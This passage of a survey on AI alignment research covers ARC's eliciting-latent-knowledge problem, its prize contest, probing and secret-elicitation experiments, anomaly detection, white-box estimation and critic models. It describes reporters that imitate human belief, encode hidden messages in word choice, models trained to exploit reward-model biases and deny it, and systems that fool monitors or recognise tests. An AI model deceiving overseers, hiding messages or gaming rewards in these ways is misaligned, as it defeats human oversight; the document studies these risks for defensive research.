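The theorem is about certainty, so it does not show that such training usually fails. It also does not rule out strategies that examine how a model arrives at its answers.

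### Penalties on the reporter's workings

Several of ARC's strategies add a penalty to the training score that is meant to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

One proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the model of human reasoning takes a million bits to write down and the dictionary takes 50,000, a penalty on length favours the translator. But the breaker can imagine a predictor whose concepts are so foreign that the dictionary takes ten million bits, while the model of human reasoning still takes a million. The penalty then favours the simulator.

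Christiano and colleagues worked through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they recognise objects by their behaviour, such as moving diagonally at a steady speed. The predictor tracks every cell. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator stores only how the object behaves. As objects grow larger, descriptions of their patterns grow faster than descriptions of their behaviour.

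Penalising slowness should favour the translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to reason through the scene from the footage. The breaker imagines a predictor with ten trillion variables, a large share of which bear on any question a human might ask. Looking up an answer then takes a long time, and the simulator is faster if the human reasoning is fairly easy.

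Christiano and colleagues were less sure of this counterexample. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as working out a message from its encrypted form, and a training set full of them might make honesty the fastest policy. An unbreakable code would not help, because neither reporter could decode it. They could not rule out that somebody would find a suitable set of questions, and they left this for further research.

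One proposal is to penalise the reporter during training for relying on late steps in the predictor's calculations. The predictor has to work out what the thief does before it can work out the resulting footage, so a reporter that waits for the footage is suspicious. In the breaker's case, a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. At this point the predictor can already tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it does not yet know whether the thief will steal it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by saying that the diamond is safe.

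### The prize contest

ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new strategies. Entrants submitted a written document and did not have to include code. To win, a strategy had to survive every counterexample ARC had already published, so that only a new one could defeat it, but it did not have to solve the problem. The rules listed nine features that the imagined world might have, and a strategy had to handle all nine at once or show that some were impossible. For example, the predictor could be arbitrarily larger than the human model, and no later action might ever expose the tampering.

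ARC also wanted the contest to support people while they learned enough about the problem to contribute. One contestant's essay, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, described the contest as mostly a way to find researchers ARC might hire.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards to eight of them. Its final account, *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, reports that ARC received 197 proposals in all. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had reserved for an especially promising new idea.

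Sixteen of the winning individuals and teams had proposed some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Truthful answers contain information about that state that a human simulator's answers lack. But a bad reporter can pass on the same information in code, perhaps by hiding a message in its choice of words. Entrants therefore restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still invent answers about things the cameras cannot show, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and use them to encode a message. Even without questions about the moon, the footage would leave many other details uncertain, especially where somebody might have tampered with it.

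Sam Marks, another winner, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. In a series of thefts, for example, thieves might put a screen showing a picture of the vault in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it going up. Almost nothing has changed in the vault since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so a truthful reporter would also change its answers abruptly.

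Three other entries suggested training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that honesty learned early would carry over. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason. Its counterexample was a predictor that at some stage starts forecasting in a completely new way. Adding a human simulator for the new part could then be easier than adding a translator.

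ARC published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries, but some counterexamples were weaker than others. For example, one strategy would compress the predictor's state until it could answer many questions but no longer reveal what a person would believe. ARC could describe a bad reporter that would defeat this strategy, but was not sure that any computer could run that reporter in a reasonable time. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered. The contest produced many written arguments and several new ideas, but no strategy that ARC regarded as a solution.

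### What the method meant for implementation

Christiano and colleagues required a strategy to pass a test on paper before it was tried in practice, and no strategy passed. The Alignment Research Center says on its website that this method lets it "rule out most algorithms on paper without ever implementing them".

The 2021 report includes pseudocode for its penalties, and a competent programmer could have turned some of it into an experiment, so missing code does not explain well why its strategies were rarely implemented. The people best placed to run such experiments had already found a case in which each strategy might fail.

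They worked this way partly because they could examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They also thought that the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the failures they feared, and that developers might urgently need a remedy soon after these failures became easy to study. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of disastrous failure at 25–50%, which he considered high enough to justify the gamble. The 2021 report gives his estimate for eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case as perhaps 50%.

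A small experiment might also have been misleading. In November 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described a simple grid world, with a diamond, two cameras and a robber, for trying out methods. ARC expected ordinary training to succeed there because, in such a simple world, the human simulator has little reason to be easier to learn than the direct translator. Success in the grid world would therefore be little evidence that a method would work on a predictor with very foreign concepts.

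But a counterexample shows only that a strategy can fail, not how often it would. The predictor that defeats the complexity penalty may never exist. Christiano and colleagues considered it possible that large language models use mostly human concepts, in which case even the simplest training might produce an honest reporter. A method that relies on models using human concepts could work well on every model anyone builds and still lose the game to a hypothetical counterexample. ARC acknowledges on its website that its approach may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

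RLHF would also have lost, because a rater who approves the refund code that pays twice is a sufficient counterexample. Its commercial success is a reason to try imperfect methods, but a weaker one where a single undetected failure could be disastrous.

Christiano and colleagues partly accepted the objection in their 2021 report. In an appendix, they described what they would do if somebody gave them a powerful AI system and very little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, including penalties that the breaker had defeated, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter warned of tampering. A bad reporter will probably repeat what a person would believe, so even one warning that no person would have given deserves attention. They thought this might work in cases like the vault, but would almost certainly fail for large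 models that search for good plans internally.

So ARC had an idea of what to build but chose to spend its time on the worst case. This is why ARC itself built no prototypes, and it fits the explanation that the researchers were not aiming at a working system.

Outsiders could have tried the plan in the appendix, but they faced a different obstacle. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, recalls that the idea made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. This is one person's recollection, but the vault example shows why such experiments are hard. To find out which reporter the training has produced, an experimenter needs cases like the last row of the table, where people are fooled but the experimenter knows the truth. Other researchers later constructed such cases artificially, while ARC turned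 to the mathematics of explaining what a neural network computes.

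## Substitute experiments for latent knowledge and the change in ARC's research

A direct translator reports what a model knows, while a human simulator reports what people would believe. Their answers differ only on questions that the people who label the training data would get wrong, and if everyone would get a question wrong, so would the experimenter. From late 2022, researchers built substitute experiments in which they knew the truth and arranged for something else, such as the model's answer or a sensor, to be wrong.

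### Probes, quirky models and faked measurements

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to identify true statements from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without using labels. Their method is called contrast-consistent search. The researchers write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then run the model on both versions and record its activations. They remove the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions so that the activations don't reveal which word was used. Finally, they fit a probe, a simple formula that turns a statement's activations into a probability p that the statement is true.

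Exactly one of the two versions is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The probe should also commit itself, since giving every statement 50% would satisfy the first condition. Training therefore minimises the average of

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 0.5 for both has a penalty of 0.25. On average, across six models and ten datasets, the probes were 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

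But a probe for any yes-or-no feature, not just truth, can satisfy the two conditions, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probe often learned to detect which word had been added. When a text included a character's opinion on the question, the probe tended to recover that opinion.

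The opinion result is the most relevant to the vault, because a person fooled by a fake diamond accepts one statement and rejects its opposite just as consistently as a person who knows the truth. Nothing in the method therefore favors the translator over the simulator. The original experiments could not show which one it finds, because people already knew the answers to the test questions.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately made models' output differ from the truth. They fine-tuned models on twelve datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They then trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. This distinguishes probes that track the truth from those that predict the model's output, which repeat Bob's mistakes.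 The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions.

So this experiment can distinguish a reporter that tells the truth from one that imitates somebody who is wrong. However, the model must still give the right answer whenever Alice is in the prompt, so training encourages it to keep that answer in a form that a simple probe can read. Training doesn't similarly encourage the predictor in the vault example to represent the diamond in human terms. Bob's errors also follow a fixed rule, which is much simpler than a model of human reasoning.

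*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original story. It contains four text datasets, one of them about diamonds in a vault. Each example has several measurements, such as sensor readings, and a model learns to predict them. The task is to distinguish examples with a good outcome from those in which something tampered with the measurements to make them all look good. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left a lot of tampering undetected.

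Here a reporter that relies on the measurements fails, because they look the same in both cases. Of the early substitutes, this one most closely matches the perfect fake that appears between two frames. But the researchers had to devise every kind of tampering themselves, and anyone who read the full description of an example could work out what had happened. Success would show that a method can determine what happened despite misleading sensors in a small world that people understand.

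### Models with something to hide

Later experiments used models trained to conceal what they know, a difficulty absent from the vault example. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but will not reveal it. The third answers personal questions, such as those about health guidelines, as though it knows whether the user is male or female, but denies knowing this.

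The last model learned from only 500 examples about gender, none of which stated the user's gender outright. Cywiński and colleagues worried that such a narrow dataset would leave an unnaturally obvious trace in the activations, so they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations. They then gave the output of various elicitation methods to a smaller language model, the auditor, and had it guess the secret. Methods that only sent text to the model and read its replies did best in all three settings, though methods that examined activations also helped.

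The team released its models and code as a public benchmark, so other researchers can compare methods on the same secrets. The benchmark measures whether a method can reveal a simple fact that a model refuses to disclose. People understand what a secret word or a user's gender is, and could check the answer immediately if the model gave it. The benchmark does not test whether a reporter trained on questions people can check will still answer truthfully on questions they cannot, so it cannot show which of ARC's two reporters a training method produces.

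*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) addressed the human simulator more directly. It trained an "honest persona" to review what a model has just written. The persona is a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers and turn on for the review, so it can draw on the model's internal state without affecting the answer.

The researchers recognised the problem that ARC had described. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the training reviews, the persona could succeed by imitating that person. They therefore produced answers under two sets of instructions. One set might include an instruction to avoid upsetting an essay's author, which the other would omit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training reviews with access to both sets of instructions and both answers, so it had information that an outside reader would not.

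Dietz and colleagues ran the main test on a copy of a model that Anthropic had designed for auditing experiments. It had been trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as higher scores for answers with irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. The table shows how often each reviewer correctly judged its answers.

| Reviewer | Answers that exploit a bias | Clean answers |
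|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary model of the same type | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The model's own score is zero by design, so the ordinary model is the fairer comparison. It had no information about the invented biases but still caught almost half of the cases by picking up on visible oddities. The persona's written reviews are stronger evidence than its score. In them it often named the particular bias, although none of its training examples contained these biases. Even in an empty conversation, it could often list several of them. An outside reader could not have done that, so the persona was using something the model had learned.

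How much the model relies on knowledge of its own reasoning in general is less certain. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave reviewers mismatched instructions and answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a model trained on its own answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on another model's answers, whose reasoning it could not remember. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning and the remaining 4.5 points to surface cues, but they call the split approximate.

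Split-personality training can therefore do better than a reviewer who sees only the answer, at least when people deliberately taught the model the hidden knowledge in ordinary words. But ARC's counterexample still applies. Giving the labeller extra information is like having the person who tampered with the vault label the footage, and ARC objected to that proposal that the reporter could learn to imitate a better-informed observer. A persona could likewise learn to predict what a reviewer with both sets of instructions would write, and would then miss whatever that reviewer misses.

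*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, by Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), presents a method for training a model on faulty labels. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, to indicate how faulty the labels are. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model can predict what such an evaluator would want.

In one experiment, a model checked a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for pointing this out and s points for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt stated the evaluator's "suggestibility", a percentage that rises with s. Training used values from 33% to 100%, and the test used 0%. In the test, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without being told this percentage. Results varied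 widely between training runs, and the model learned to use the percentage in six of nine.

This is an easier problem than the vault. Whenever s was below 1 (a suggestibility below about 67%), honesty already earned more reward than flattery during training, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. In the vault, no training example rewards the reporter for saying that the diamond is gone when people believe it is there. Harris and colleagues also suggest that a model might use the description to infer which real evaluator is grading it, and ignore a description of an evaluator that does not exist.

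A second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. The model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% without the labels. Before any slanted training, the same model scored 82.0%, though it refused more often. The labels reduced the damage from the slanted data but did not eliminate it. Neither experiment involved questions that people cannot check, so neither could show whether the model had become a translator or was simulating a stricter person.

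### Explanations in place of a reporter

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a different approach from these experiments, called mechanistic anomaly detection. The method would look for the reason behind a model's prediction and raise an alarm when the same prediction came about for a different reason.

Suppose that in a large set of examples without tampering, a predictor forecasts a steady image of the diamond. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the predicted image is the same but the explanation no longer applies. ARC argued that this holds even for a replica that matches the diamond atom by atom. Normally the arrangement stays the same because small disturbances cannot change it, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance carefully engineered to leave no trace.

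This approach doesn't train a reporter, so there is no risk of training a human simulator instead. But it requires a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in networks that no person understands. ARC had neither, and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

The 2022 plan did include experiments for other researchers. In one, a trainer secretly teaches a model to behave differently on certain inputs, and a detector must identify outputs produced by this hidden mechanism. Another uses the Game of Life, with two sensors far apart on the grid. In training, the second sensor always fires 200 steps after the first because a single moving pattern, a glider, passes both. The detector must identify cases where two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors with the same timing.

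In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a range of detectors on Alice-and-Bob models. The detectors compared a model's internal features on new questions with those on trusted ones. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. This is a poor result for practical use, but the experiments did not test ARC's full idea, because the detectors contained no explanation of the model's behaviour.

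### Objections from a former researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. He set out his objections in three posts, which ARC recommended to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi's greatest concern was that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and any deeper reason lies in American history. An explanation of the model has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given, as a fact about the data, that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, it explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given. Explaining too much is also a problem. If a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon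 orbits the Earth, a search for the best explanation of the model might use all its compute rediscovering gravity.

He also doubted that anyone could separate suspicious reasons from new ones. Thieves might attack the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, a method absent from the training examples, and the AI might shoot them down so that the diamond drops back into place. The diamond would be safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar drill might trigger a false alarm.

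ARC answered that tampering is fragile. If the AI carries out only half of a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of an honest plan, the thief may escape, but all the cameras will show the same events. Matolcsi thought this idea was clever but pointed out a case where it fails. If the thief is also trying to fake the footage, an honest AI that does half its work will protect only half the cameras, and their footage will conflict with the footage from the rest. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

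One ARC researcher replied that a formal theory of explanations would probably be useful even if these applications failed, but conceded after further discussion that any realistic use would have to deal with brute facts from the data. Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. He said ARC now aimed to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. It would accept brute facts only about the outside data, and would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts should not accept it without explanation. This is a reasonable way to draw Matolcsi's line, but ARC has not tested it because it cannot yet explain networks in the purely computational setting.

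### Matching random sampling

Christiano's answer reflects a narrower goal that ARC adopted in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* assumes that a developer has a program that can recognise catastrophic outputs from an AI system. The developer wants to know how often the system produces them and to train it until it almost never does. The obvious method, running the system on random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs, is hopeless if they are rare.

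Knowing how the system works can help enormously. Say the program reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Estimating the three conditions separately takes roughly 3 million.

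Few networks will have such a convenient structure, so ARC's general conjecture is more modest. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that every network has an estimator, based on the network's structure, that is at least as accurate as sampling in the same time. Given the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator's average squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. For example, if ε = 0.01, the estimator can use as much time as 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error should be at most 0.005.

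The estimator may use a written explanation of the network, about as long as the network's list of parameters. An algorithm reads this explanation, so no person has to understand it. The explanation could simply state the answer to one question, so ARC requires the estimates to be good on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", though it has no formal definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) illustrates the rule by comparing how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors and how many have an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 30 more with an even count than with an odd count. Sampling would estimate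 a surplus of 3% across all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator assumes by default that both kinds are equally common and that one number is no evidence about the next, so it counts only the surplus it has seen, 30 in a billion. If this assumption is wrong, ARC expects a structural reason that someone could add to the explanation.

The rule matters because an AI system may behave well on every test input because it recognises tests. But the new goal leaves out the hardest part of the old one, which is that a sufficiently capable system might fool the program that recognises catastrophes, much as the thief fools the cameras. *Competing with sampling* lists this as a separate problem and mostly sets it aside. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to catch such deception, but by June 2026 it was "mostly on the back burner", according to the Alignment Research Center overview. Nobody had managed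 to state it as a precise conjecture.

### A contest with a score

The narrower goal gave ARC a problem that other people could work on. In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entrants to write a program that receives the weights of a neural network and estimates its average output over random inputs. The networks are untrained, with random weights. They had 8 hidden layers of 256 units in the announcement and 16 layers of 1,024 units in the second phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

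AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, gets its reference answers by running each network on a very large number of inputs. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, or by one half if it uses less than half the budget. The lowest score wins, and the prizes total $100,000.

ARC begins with random networks because trained ones are too hard for now. Nobody had yet fully interpreted even the small trained models in its *AlgZoo* collection, which all have fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC plans to find good estimators for random networks and then work out how each step of training should change those estimators. The first stage is still incomplete. ARC's methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

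*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a visitor who could not see how to turn the original problem into experiments. The contest avoids this difficulty because it has a right answer for every network, a baseline to beat, starter code and an automatic score. Entrants produced working programs within weeks. This suggests that the lack of a definite task had been an obstacle for ARC's research, but the contest supplied a task, code and prize money together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered.

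This is still not the task that research on eliciting latent knowledge needed. A random network has learned nothing about the world, so it has no knowledge to elicit. People can also find the right answer by brute force, as AIcrowd does. A perfect score would not show whether any method can distinguish a safe diamond from a convincing picture of one.

A good score also doesn't require much understanding of the network, since the rules allow any method. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), the entrant skye_nygaard describes a first-phase program that runs every network on the same carefully spaced inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. It scored 4.2 times better than a sampling reference on the public test networks. A second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes a weighted average of two estimates, three quarters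 from an analysis of the weights and one quarter from sampling. ARC expects the best programs to avoid sampling altogether but wants to find out what works.

Even if ARC found the kind of winning method it hopes for, it would have only one part of its plan. It would still need to detect structure as training creates it, handle real-world inputs and define what counts as good behaviour. ARC admits in its June overview that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of detecting structure during training.

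The theory has also had a setback, the disproof of ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling, by a small margin. With m samples, sampling's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture required the mechanistic estimator's squared errors to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they had estimators that achieve this for several kinds of problem, and a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, is unaffected.

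Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director and treats its research as a backup in case existing alignment methods stop working. He describes the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. ARC could not expect this with the 2021 problem, because a strategy could survive every known counterexample and still have an undiscovered one.

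## Three related schemes with different fates: recursive reward modelling, imitative generalisation and market making

Recursive reward modelling (2018), market making (2020) and imitative generalisation (2020) are also schemes for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. None began as a finished algorithm. Developers have since adopted a piece of recursive reward modelling, but hardly anybody has tried the other two, even in a toy experiment.

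In May 2020, Hubinger compared eleven proposals using four criteria, which show what alignment researchers looked for in such schemes at the time. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues the objective rather than one that only appears to. Training competitiveness is whether a developer ahead of its rivals could use the procedure without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work that people want from advanced AI.

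Five of the eleven proposals are versions of iterated amplification, and Hubinger describes recursive reward modelling as effectively another. Debate is also on the list. Most of the verdicts depend on open questions, such as whether honest arguments win debates. None of the four criteria covers whether a developer could benefit from part of a scheme, and the three schemes in the comparison group differ most in this respect.

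### Agents that help people judge the next agent

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed applying RLHF repeatedly, with help from the agents it produces.

1. People train a first agent, A1, on a task they can judge without help.
2. A1 helps people judge the work of a second agent, A2, on a broader task. Their judgements train A2.
3. A2 helps people judge a third agent, A3, and so on.

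For example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read a whole novel for every judgement. Helper agents could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, so people could train the helpers first. Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that uses a learned reward instead of imitation. OpenAI's raters did something similar when they used a model's earlier summaries to help them judge its summaries of books.

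The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold again if the agent must also explain its answer. They describe the benefit of a helper in logical notation. Without a helper, an agent is trained to find an x that satisfies a condition, written ∃x φ(x). With one helper, it is trained to find an x that satisfies the condition for every y, written ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). In the refund example, x is a version of the code and y is an objection to it, so A2 looks for code that survives every objection A1 can raise. Each further agent adds another quantifier.

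Two problems could undermine the recursion. The first is that people have to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect nobody checks. If one helper checks the refund code's style and another checks its speed, nobody catches the double payment. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could look for omissions. The second problem, which they left open, is whether a helper's small mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent, and so on up the chain.

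Their aims were more practical than those of the early work on debate and latent knowledge. They wanted "a minimal viable product" that would make new systems more aligned than existing ones without much expense to developers or loss of performance.

### Critics for human raters

The simplest helper is a critic, a model that points out flaws in an answer while a person rates it. Leike was well placed to develop one because he had worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He co-wrote both of OpenAI's main papers on critics.

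The first was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned language models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also exposed flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed to leave out relevant knowledge they had, which is a problem for a recursive scheme because it needs models to report everything they detect.

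OpenAI then turned to code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had just caught it. They used this data to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques through RLHF. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, although most of those tasks did not involve code.

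CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it caught alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI said in its announcement that people reviewing ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, and that the company was beginning to use such critics in its RLHF labelling. OpenAI also cautioned that it had trained CriticGPT on fairly short answers, and that some tasks might be too complex even for an expert with this kind of help.

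OpenAI and Anthropic later made AI review a routine part of their own software development. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it reported that its coding agent Codex reviewed the vast majority of the company's code changes and caught hundreds of issues a day, often before a person had looked. In March 2026 Anthropic released a similar reviewer to customers. It reported that it used such a system on nearly all its own code changes and that people decided whether to approve them.

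These reviewers help people decide which code goes into a product. The companies have not said how much the reviewers' comments also affect the rewards used to train the next model, so code review is only loosely an example of recursive reward modelling.

Developers have therefore adopted one layer of assistance, in which a critic helps people judge another model's work, but they are not known to have adopted the recursion. CriticGPT is an A1 because people judged its critiques without help from an earlier critic, and the ChatGPT models whose code it reviewed correspond to A2. No public account describes an A2 that then helped people train an A3 for a broader task.

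RLAIF probably removed much of the reason to continue with recursive reward modelling, which keeps a person in every round. Once an AI critic finds more bugs than a contractor does, a developer can have an AI judge supply the ratings and save the contractor's time. The longer the work being rated, the more time this saves.

Assistance can also make people worse at catching the assistant's mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found when they had a model split tasks into parts. They also tested simpler help, in which Claude Sonnet offered three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On one set of deception problems, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time.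 When the task was to judge an agent's plans, accuracy on unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

This comparison also lacked random assignment, and it involved a list of candidate answers rather than a critique. A critic that only points out flaws may mislead people less. But as in amplification, the next agent would train on any mistakes that people accept from a helper, so errors could accumulate in the recursive scheme. Using only one layer of assistance limits the damage.

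### Knowledge that people can read

Imitative generalisation tries to give people the knowledge a model has learned from data, in a form they can read and use themselves. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) introduced the idea, and Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) explained a simplified version.

Barnes uses the example of sorting photographs of dogs by breed. The labellers know what dogs look like but don't know the breeds. They have a labelled collection, D, in which every husky stands on snow, and they want labels for a second collection, D′, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on D may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits D as well as a correct description of huskies does, but it fails for huskies on grass.

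The scheme looks for a text Z, here a set of instructions for labelling, that makes the following score as high as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how probable a person finds the instructions before looking at the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person assigns to label y for photograph x, assuming the instructions are true. The sum covers every labelled photograph in D.

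Suppose D contains ten huskies on snow and ten greyhounds on grass. The table scores three possible texts, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Instructions (Z) | Prior(Z) | Probability given to each correct label | log Prior(Z) | Sum over 20 photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are fluffy and look like wolves, and greyhounds are tall and thin | 1 in 100 | 95% | −4.6 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
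| A picture shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | −13.8 | −1.0 | −14.8 |
| The two breeds look the same | 1 in 10 | 50% | −2.3 | −13.9 | −16.2 |

The first two texts predict the labels equally well, but a person finds the second absurd. The third is the easiest to believe but predicts worst. The first is therefore chosen, and people use it to label a random sample of D′. They recognise a husky on grass because it is still fluffy. A final model trains on their labels and then labels the rest of D′. Because people do the generalising from snow to grass, the model only has to imitate them on the kind of photographs it trained on.

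With enough data, the second term can outweigh the first. If people using the snow rule gave each correct label a probability of 96% instead of 95%, about 880 photographs would be enough for the rule to score higher overall. The search therefore has to find a sensible text that predicts at least nearly as well as the absurd ones.

People don't need this method to identify dog breeds, because breed guides exist. Christiano meant it for problems such as forecasting from billions of past examples, more than any person could study. For such a problem, a developer would have to build several things.

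- **Models of the prior and the likelihood.** People cannot score every candidate text and every prediction, so models have to learn to predict their judgements. Barnes suggests training them on comparisons between pairs, as in RLHF. They also need fresh judgements as the search moves on to new texts.
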